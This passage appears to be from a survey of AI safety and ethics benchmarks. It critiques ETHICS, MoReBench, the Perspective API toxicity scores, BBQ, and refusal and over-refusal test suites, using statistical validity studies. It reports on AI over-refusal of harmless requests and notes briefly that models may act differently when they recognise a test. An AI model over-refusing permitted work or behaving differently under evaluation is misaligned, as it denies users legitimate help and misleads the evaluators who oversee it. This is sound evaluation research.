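For utilitarianism, the model gives each scenario a number, and it gets the item right if the number is higher for the scenario that people ranked as more pleasant. Only the order counts, so the score doesn't reflect how much worse one scenario is than the other. One pair contrasts biting into a sour apple with eating a laundry detergent pod. In another, a character goes on a first date, and their mother insists either on text messages or on coming along. Getting either pair wrong lowers the model's score by the same amount.

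Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out hard cases. They count breaking into a building as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. They avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing, had other workers relabel the examples, and threw out those with low agreement. All the workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The remaining examples cover roughly the part of morality on which these workers agree.

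Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), two researchers trained in philosophy, later relabelled 100 random items from each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics categories in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*. They disagreed with the workers' ranking in 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context, and that a model could answer 18% of the deontology items just by knowing what is physically impossible. In an invented example, a character won't walk the dog because the dog is on the moon, and a model could reject that excuse without any idea of what people owe each other.

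Because the samples contained only 100 items, the 19% figure could correspond to about 12% to 28% of the full set. This figure is also the less damaging of the two main findings. The workers had to say which scenario a typical American would find more pleasant, and a philosophy degree doesn't give anyone special knowledge of that. The disagreement shows that some labels are disputed, which is a problem for a dataset meant to contain clear cases, but it doesn't show that the workers were wrong. The items about physical impossibility are harder to defend because answering them doesn't require ethics.

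Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also argue that the tasks don't match the theories they are named after. A utilitarian can believe in rules and will choose the ones with the best consequences, but the deontology items don't test the reasons for choosing a rule. Every major theory has room for character traits, so a task about traits isn't specific to virtue ethics. Ranking scenarios by pleasantness fits only hedonistic utilitarianism, in which pleasure and pain are all that matter. Renaming the tasks could fix much of this. A dataset called "which of these would most people find more pleasant?" would be accurately named and might be quite useful.

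Finally, a model that predicts moral judgements may not act on them. Hendrycks and colleagues said their dataset measures ethical knowledge, so this limitation matters mainly when people read its scores as evidence of good behaviour.

### What came after ETHICS

Some successors kept the old design, including *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset that has the same categories and also excludes examples on which the judges split. Others changed the task. Scenarios in older tests tend to highlight the morally relevant facts, so *Discerning What Matters* (2025) introduces scenarios in which a model has to separate those facts from irrelevant details.

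*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of checking its verdict against a correct answer. For 1,000 moral dilemmas, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as whether a response considers everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second language model decides whether the response meets it. As a check, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the scoring did not noticeably favour one side. The reasoning of the 2025 models in the study met about four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other.

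Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reread the criteria and attributed much of that poor result to them. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores on the same answers by an average of 18.4 points. When models wrote rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had done, the best model captured 89% of the human considerations, while its open-ended answers scored about 71%.

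The rewriting result is more convincing. On the rubric-writing task, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 86% and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger one. The task therefore probably rewards long, general lists as well as moral insight. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that listing considerations is different from organizing them into a sound answer.

Even perfect criteria would leave doubt about why a model gives the answers it does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). A model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict makes imitation harder, but a model can imitate written reasoning too.

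### Whether any benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that better test questions won't help because no benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. They kept this conclusion in the version published in 2025 but softened one step in the argument. In the draft, they call it incoherent to ask whether a system's decision is "in fact" moral, whereas in the published version they call the question "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)".

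Some researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as tests for driverless cars. Philosophers invented such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, and designed them to have no right answer. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The Moral Machine, an online game, asked players around the world whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A company could train its car to match the players' choices, get a high score, and advertise the car as more ethical than a rival's. But the score would only measure agreement with the average player, and what people say they want doesn't determine what a car ought to do.

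LaCroix and Luccioni argue more generally that a benchmark needs correct answers to compare a system with, and that in ethics those would have to be moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings, and error theorists hold that all moral claims are false. If either group is right, an ethics benchmark has nothing to be accurate about. Even if moral facts exist, LaCroix and Luccioni say, benchmarking fails because no dataset can cover the endless variety of rare situations in the world.

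They argue that a dataset recording what people agree on in morality would measure social conventions, which differ from place to place. This is part of their response to the objection that engineers could build a system that recognizes right and wrong, since they can build one that recognizes unicorns, which don't exist. They reply that people agree on what a unicorn looks like, and that the pictures used to build such a system are real.

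This answer is a large concession, because under it a benchmark of conventions is acceptable as long as nobody calls it a benchmark of ethics. The argument about dilemmas doesn't apply to ETHICS, which left them out, or to MoReBench, which doesn't score the verdict. The argument from rare situations would also rule out driving tests, yet an examiner can learn something about a driver from a few miles of road. LaCroix and Luccioni reply in effect that moral mistakes are more serious than a lost game of chess. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before trusting a score, but it doesn't make measurement impossible.

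So the argument holds against tests that claim to measure ethics as such or hide whose values they use, but not against tests that say openly what they compare a system with. ETHICS is somewhere in between, because it refers to predicting "widespread moral judgments", which is a fair description, but its name and categories suggest that it measures more. A companion set to MoReBench does better. It tells the model to reason according to one of five moral theories and marks the answer by criteria written for that theory, so the score is meaningful even to people who don't believe the theory is true.

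The standpoint of the main MoReBench set is less explicit. About 83% of its experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the same countries the ETHICS workers came from.

LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because the word "values" raises the question of whose values they are. This is more honest, but it leaves open the harder question of which values are worth matching. A system could match a cruel employer's values perfectly and get full marks for alignment with them.

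Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, help explain why test designers so easily overlook the values in their work. They compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests and draw on the philosophical idea of a thick concept, a term that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone "cruel", for example, says something about what they did and condemns it. "Intelligent" is also a thick concept. A researcher who defines such a word for a test has to decide what deserves praise or blame, even if it feels like a technical decision about data. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark designers to consider these choices and write them down.

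### Toxicity and the Perspective API

"Toxic" is another word that both describes and condemns. For much of the past decade, AI researchers relied on the definition used by the Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test built on Perspective. It uses 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is cut in half, and a language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations. Perspective scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The results include the average of the highest score for each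 prompt and the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation.

GPT-3 produced at least one toxic output in 25 attempts for 50% of harmless prompts. A 2.7% chance of toxicity per attempt is enough to produce that result, if the attempts are independent and the prompts equally risky. The metric suits someone who worries about the worst output a user might see, but it would mislead someone who read it as the share of GPT-3's text that was toxic.

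Gehman and colleagues used a classifier because there was too much text for people to read. They compared its classifications with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an earlier model. The classifications matched for 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. They also warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

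Many later users were less careful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Some presented its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without saying that these are different constructs. The instrument had problems of its own:

- **Definition.** Jigsaw's public definition required a comment to be rude and likely to drive people away. The instructions for the people who labelled the training data accepted either.
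- **Context.** Perspective scored a text without knowing who was speaking to whom, so it could not separate an insult from a friend's joke or a reclaimed slur.
- **Scale.** Gehman and colleagues read the score as a probability of toxicity. Jigsaw had set the scale on data that were half toxic, which is unlike almost any real collection of text.
- **Language.** One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

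Jigsaw also retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public set of benchmarks. On the main toxicity metric, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

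Retraining was defensible, since slurs change and the early versions had known biases. But it meant that a new model's score wasn't directly comparable with an older published one, because the two had been measured differently.

Developers used Perspective to filter training data as well as to grade models. If it wrongly flagged text in African American English, filtering would remove some of that text and give the model less chance to learn the dialect. Perspective would then give the model a good score because the model seldom produced text that Perspective flagged. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop confirmed errors instead of exposing them. They acknowledge that they have not measured the size of this effect, and that their criticism partly reflects how much Jigsaw published. Rival companies disclosed less, so their tools may have been worse. In real-world tests, Perspective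 detected hate speech very poorly but still beat the academic models.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for ending the service.

People will still recognize toxic language after that date, but researchers won't be able to score new models on the scale RealToxicityPrompts used or check published results. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers could use these scores to build a successor that imitates the old scale, but it would also reproduce Perspective's errors, and the archive doesn't show how Perspective would have scored a sentence that nobody had submitted.

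Jigsaw's definition will partly survive in other software, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released. Like Jigsaw's service, OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories and a model that the company can change without renaming it. Newer "guard" models take a written policy as part of their input. This makes the definition visible, but whoever writes the policy can change it from one study to the next.

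Researchers let Perspective's scores define toxicity instead of first agreeing on a definition and treating the tool as one imperfect way to measure it. They therefore have no independent standard for judging whether a replacement measures the same thing.

### Repairs

Some of these faults are easy to fix in principle. Benchmark makers can proofread items, record the version of every scoring tool and publish their instructions to labellers. Faults that involve competing meanings are harder to fix.

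Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, object to rankings more than to tests, because different applications raise different concerns and no model can be the fairest for every purpose. They propose suites of fairness tests that show several kinds of harm side by side, without naming a winner. A similar report on the fictional law schools would have listed 90 and 70 for one school and 70 and 90 for the other, so readers would have seen that the schools differed. But readers can still add up the columns themselves, and a magazine could publish the resulting ranking, as *U.S. News* did with public data on the law schools that withdrew. Grouping tests into a suite also doesn't fix badly written questions.

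Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, work on the definition that should come before the items. They break unfairness into three parts that a tester must specify:

1. The harm or benefit that people receive from the system.
2. The morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference to it.
3. The morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference.

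Suppose a chatbot gives career advice, and the benefit to the user is how ambitious and useful that advice is. The user's qualifications should determine the advice, and a name that suggests the user's sex should not affect it. A tester could send the same question and qualifications under different names and compare the answers. This makes a fairness test possible even though no later record shows which advice was right.

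The scheme doesn't determine what belongs in each part. In the lending example, the gap is zero if the auditors treat income as decisive and 15 points if they treat it as arbitrary. But they would have to write down their choice, so a critic could object to it directly.

Another fix is to keep disagreement in the labels. ETHICS and JETHICS discard items people disagree on, and many other datasets record only the majority's answer. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that toxicity scores reflect how much people agree, and that researchers record systematic disagreement by the labellers' identity and by the group a comment targets.

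Suppose a hundred people label a comment about a small religious group. The ten who belong to the group all call it toxic, and the other ninety don't. The majority label is "not toxic". A score of 10% is a little better, but it would be the same if the ten who objected were scattered across the sample. Only a breakdown by group shows that all the labelers from the religious group found the comment toxic.

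This repair has drawbacks. Publishing the labellers' backgrounds exposes personal information, often about people who already face abuse. Agreement among labellers also doesn't measure severity, since a hundred people can agree that a mild insult is rude and split over a veiled threat. A website's moderators, who have to delete a comment or leave it up, can see from the breakdown whom they would be overruling, but they still have to decide whose judgement should count.

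## Statistical studies: whether safety scores follow the concepts they name

Close reading can reveal faulty questions, but not whether the faults change which models score well. To find out, researchers run many models on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together. They can then check convergent and discriminant validity, for example by testing whether bias benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other than with mathematics tests.

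### Comparing benchmarks by their scores

The simplest tool is rank correlation, which measures how closely the rankings of models on two benchmarks match. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and a result near 0 means that a model's rank on one benchmark does not help predict its rank on the other.

Here are the ranks of five fictional models on three tests. A model scores well on a refusal test by declining harmful requests, and on an over-refusal test by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

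| Model | Refusal test 1 | Refusal test 2 | Over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Spearman's formula is ρ = 1 − 6D ÷ [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For the two refusal tests, D is 4 and ρ is 0.8. For refusal test 1 and the over-refusal test, D is 36 and ρ is −0.8. Because ρ depends only on how the models rank, two tests can have a ρ of 1 even if nearly every answer passes one test and fails the other.

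Item response theory works with single questions instead of totals. Psychologists developed it for exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and usually a discrimination, a:

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when the question's discrimination, a, is 1 and 95% when a is 3, so a question with high discrimination separates models sharply. The term "ability" comes from exams, and on a refusal test it may only mean readiness to refuse.

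Researchers can then test whether one ability score per model is enough to predict which questions it passes. If two or three scores per model give much better predictions, the questions depend on more than one trait.

### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

The broadest study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), tested 53 models, 43 of them open, on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks are described as measuring capabilities such as reasoning, and the other 39 as measuring some aspect of safety.

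The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model followed the answer format. One of these instructed models to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

The researchers grouped the remaining 48 benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models alike. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and "safety detection" (recognizing unsafe text) often had correlations near or below zero. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. The gap was wider among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak old models don't explain it.

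The analysis of single questions gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues compared predictions based on one trait per model for a pair of benchmarks with predictions based on a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits raised accuracy by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label and by 0.012 for capability benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for the safety benchmarks means they had less in common.

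One likely reason is that researchers mean different things by the same label. Among the bias benchmarks, DiscrimEval checks whether a model's decisions on matters such as loans and scholarships change with a person's race, gender or age. Another benchmark tests "difference awareness" and rewards a model for treating groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that ignored group membership everywhere could do well on the first and badly on the second. This long-standing disagreement over what fairness requires lowers the correlation even when neither test is mistaken.

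Desai and colleagues therefore don't take weak correlations as proof of poor construction. They compare some safety concepts to the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. These signs needn't rise and fall together, and the total is useful partly because each sign can reveal a different problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed", because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one shared ability.

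This argument supports reporting a total that includes all the parts, but it does little to support a developer who reports a single bias benchmark. If the parts of bias are independent, a good result on one is no evidence about the rest.

### Shared design and shared concepts

Two benchmarks can also agree because their designers built them alike. Desai and colleagues took the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and tried to predict how closely each pair would agree from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a set text, and free answers that another language model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138.

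When the researchers divided the formats into only two kinds, with or without a language-model judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the concept no longer added any explanatory power. This result is weaker than it looks, because every benchmark with a judge tested refusal and only one refusal benchmark had no judge, so a regression can do little to separate the two factors. That one exception still suggests that format matters. It is a multiple-choice test, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

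The bias benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed much better than gender scores from two different benchmarks, the opposite of what we would expect if "gender bias" were one quality. The average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than between benchmarks on the same group, so the average between benchmarks was at most 0.28.

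### What BBQ's accuracy score measures

BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, is the study's best example of a misleading name. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 templates about stereotypes that have caused documented harm, and expanded them into 58,492 questions. Each template has an ambiguous version, which doesn't contain the answer, and a disambiguated version, which does. One of the items on age goes roughly like this:

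| Version | What the model reads | Who was forgetful? | Who was not forgetful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | New members of a book club meet the two organizers, who are 78 and 22. | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disambiguated | The same, plus: the older organizer greets everybody, while the younger one hangs back, unable to recall some names. | The 22-year-old | The 78-year-old |

A model that associates old age with forgetfulness may pick the 78-year-old for the first question in either version. But a model without that association can make the same mistake if it misses the sentence about the names or fails to recognize that the short version doesn't give enough information to answer. Reasoning helps with both versions, and an accuracy score counts errors from bias and errors from misreading the same way.

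Desai and colleagues found that models' ranks on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their ranks on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This difference is moderate, and because the bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other, almost any of them might seem not to belong with the rest.

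BBQ's designers had not meant accuracy to stand alone. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), they proposed four numbers: an accuracy and a bias score for each kind of question. The bias score looks only at answers that name a person, and asks how many of them fit the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the designers multiply the result by the error rate:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share that fit the stereotype − 1).

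Suppose two models each answer 100 ambiguous questions, on which naming a person is always an error. The first model names a person 40 times, 20 times in line with the stereotype and 20 times against it, so its accuracy is 60% and its bias score is 0. The second names a person only 10 times, always in line with the stereotype, so its accuracy is 90% and its bias score is 0.1. Anyone who reads only the accuracy will prefer the second model, even though all of its errors follow the stereotype.

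On the disambiguated questions, Parrish and colleagues found that the models they tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it contradicted one. They treated this gap, which an overall accuracy score does not show, as evidence of bias.

Even so, developers publish accuracy. Desai and colleagues looked at eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. For the other eight releases, developers reported none of the bias benchmarks in the study.

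An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compared each half of BBQ separately with a score for general capability. The correlation was 0.77 for the disambiguated half and −0.37 for the ambiguous half. In that sample, the link with capability came from the half that is close to a reading exercise. Desai and colleagues averaged the halves, but they explain their result with an item from the ambiguous half, about which of two gym-goers is strong. Their explanation may hold for newer models, but it would be more convincing if they had reported each half separately.

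### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues included BBQ among many benchmarks in their study of how far safety scores merely follow a model's general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects from grade-school mathematics to medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varied most between models, and it captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then reversed any safety metric on which a high number was bad, and calculated each safety metric's rank correlation with the capability score.

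| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Predicting moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as a proxy for human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions across groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
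| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability. A company could therefore raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and present the increase as an advance in ethics. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ETHICS, co-wrote the paper, and the result fits his earlier description of the dataset as a test of moral knowledge.

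The choice of formula can decide whether a score tracks capability. A language model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers measure this with the calibration error, which compares the two directly, or with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better on both. Here are two fictional models that answer 100 questions each:

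| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 95% every time | 85 | 10 points | 0.14 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second gets the better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with the calibration error.

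These correlations need careful reading in both directions. A high one doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, because some safety properties may really improve with capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably give less dangerous medical advice. And a low one is no sign of quality, as Ren and colleagues point out. CrowS-Pairs has a low correlation with capability, but it is also full of muddled sentence pairs, and a test whose results are partly random will correlate weakly with everything. (Ren and colleagues also want to judge safety research by its separation from capability, which is a proposal about priorities and needs its own defence.)

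Newer evidence also shows that models' scores on different capability benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Desai and colleagues couldn't separate reasoning from knowledge either. In their study, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were slightly more closely linked to capability benchmarks than to other kinds of safety benchmark, with an average difference of only 0.04.

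Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on WMDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but won't share it. The difference matters because someone who steals the model or gets past its refusals could obtain the knowledge it withholds.

### Refusal and over-refusal

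Statistical studies can also confirm that the names of safety benchmarks match a real difference in behaviour, and the clearest case is refusal and over-refusal. Researchers built over-refusal benchmarks because refusal benchmarks give full marks to a model that declines every request, so they can't detect excessive caution. In the data from Desai and colleagues, the average correlation between the two kinds of benchmark was −0.42. Treating refusal and over-refusal as separate traits improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, agreed far better with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

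A negative correlation across models doesn't mean every developer must trade one for the other. The correlation was −0.51 among the older models in the study and −0.30 among the newer ones, which may mean developers are getting better at avoiding both errors. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) rated 11 models on safety and usefulness. GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe answers but scored low on usefulness in every area, while Qwen3.6-27B was considerably more useful and still gave unsafe answers less than 15% of the time in most areas.

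Averaging refusal and over-refusal scores hides how a model does on each. Suppose a safety suite contains three refusal tests and one over-refusal test. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on each refusal test and 0 on the over-refusal test, for an average of 75. A model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests and answers 85% of the harmless ones averages only 73.75. With one test of each kind, the averages would be 50 and 77.5. Whoever chooses the mix of tests therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much refusing a harmless question about a frozen program matters compared with answering a question about a bomb.

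### Three studies of harmful requests

Three studies from 2026 examine the refusal benchmarks in more detail. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete results, they used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce the correlations in those results. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models, and three accounted for 77%.

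| Factor | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated strongly with each other, at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test. This matches the result of Desai and colleagues with a larger set of models.

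The names of the other two factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench shares one with a health benchmark. The groupings may instead reflect how answers are scored, since the three groups match the three scoring methods in the table's last column. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell whether the scoring or the subject produced the groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarize a pattern and are "not necessarily validated constructs", and that their data can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

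*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether even a single refusal benchmark measures one thing. It started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, that might all measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 models on 398 usable items. HarmBench includes direct harmful requests, requests set within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

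The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best version with a single trait assigned a typical probability of about 72% to what the model actually did, compared with 77% for a version with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of request. Both figures are geometric averages calculated from the study's measure of prediction error. The copyright trait was the most distinct. Its correlations with the traits for direct and contextual requests were 0.45 and 0.60, while those two traits had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorized it. A model can therefore pass such an item because it hasn't memorized the text. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point.

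They also used differential item functioning, a method that testing specialists adopted in the 1970s to find biased exam questions. After matching OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall refusal score, they found 13 items that the two companies' models still passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one remained. An apparent difference between developers on a particular question may therefore come from combining different kinds of questions in one score. They acknowledge that it may also be real, because matching on a narrow set of items can hide a true difference in that area. The comparison is also small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, many of them closely related.

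Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts from the scorers, which the other studies do not do. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies, gave every set of prompts to 13 open models, and had all five scorers judge the same answers.

The scorers often disagreed about the same answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four marked between 12% and 45% unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost any answer unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench's scorer, the most lenient here, requires specific harmful details. Across the whole experiment, the median standard deviation in the share of unsafe answers was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat this comparison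 as suggestive because it covers only 13 models. Changing the scorer or prompts had the most effect on models in the middle of the ranking. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places, while the safest and least safe models mostly kept their positions.

The benchmarks also agreed much more about some harms than about others. For each harm, the table compares the average agreement between benchmarks on that harm with the average agreement between that harm and other harms within one benchmark. If scores depend more on the harm than on the benchmark, the first number should be larger.

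| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all narrowly. Privacy did worst, and the prompts on which the scorers disagreed help explain why. Suppose a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, and the model explains in general terms. One scorer penalizes any substantive explanation, while another rates the answer unsafe only if it gives step-by-step instructions. These rules reflect different judgments about when knowledge becomes assistance, and a privacy score doesn't show which judgment was applied.

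None of the three studies supports a single number for safety, but two of them seem to disagree about refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench groups closely with another refusal benchmark, while Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench measures more than one trait. This is partly because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main analysis gave each model one ability score per benchmark before looking for factors, so it couldn't detect a split inside HarmBench. The choice of items probably also contributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, which is almost exactly what remains of Stewart and colleagues' 398 after removing the 100 on copyright. Without the copyright items, HarmBench is much closer to a test of one trait.

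*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) concludes that refusal has a single dimension. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the largest factor was more than seven times the size of the next. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which the paper calls borderline. This conclusion is compatible with the HarmBench audit. A dominant factor shows that models have a general tendency to refuse, and the audit found that this tendency alone predicts their behaviour less well than several traits do. In HarmBench, too, most harms other than copyright were fairly highly correlated with each other, at about 0.65 to 0.85.

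The remaining differences can matter to someone choosing a model. *Beyond Binary Labels* compares three models with nearly identical overall rates of unsafe answers. Their rates for crime and violence differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but within that category, the rates for animal welfare differed by 8.3 points.

### Agreement between tests and harm in the world

These studies all compare tests with other tests, so they can't detect a fault that the tests share. Desai and colleagues, for example, saved computing time by leaving out every benchmark that needed more than one exchange with the model. If some models give dangerous help only after a long conversation, all 56 benchmarks could miss it and still agree with each other. Models may also act differently when they recognize a test.

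Shared faults can even increase the agreement between benchmarks. If two refusal benchmarks use judges that misclassify polite openings as refusals, both will overrate the models that open politely, and the correlation between their scores will rise.

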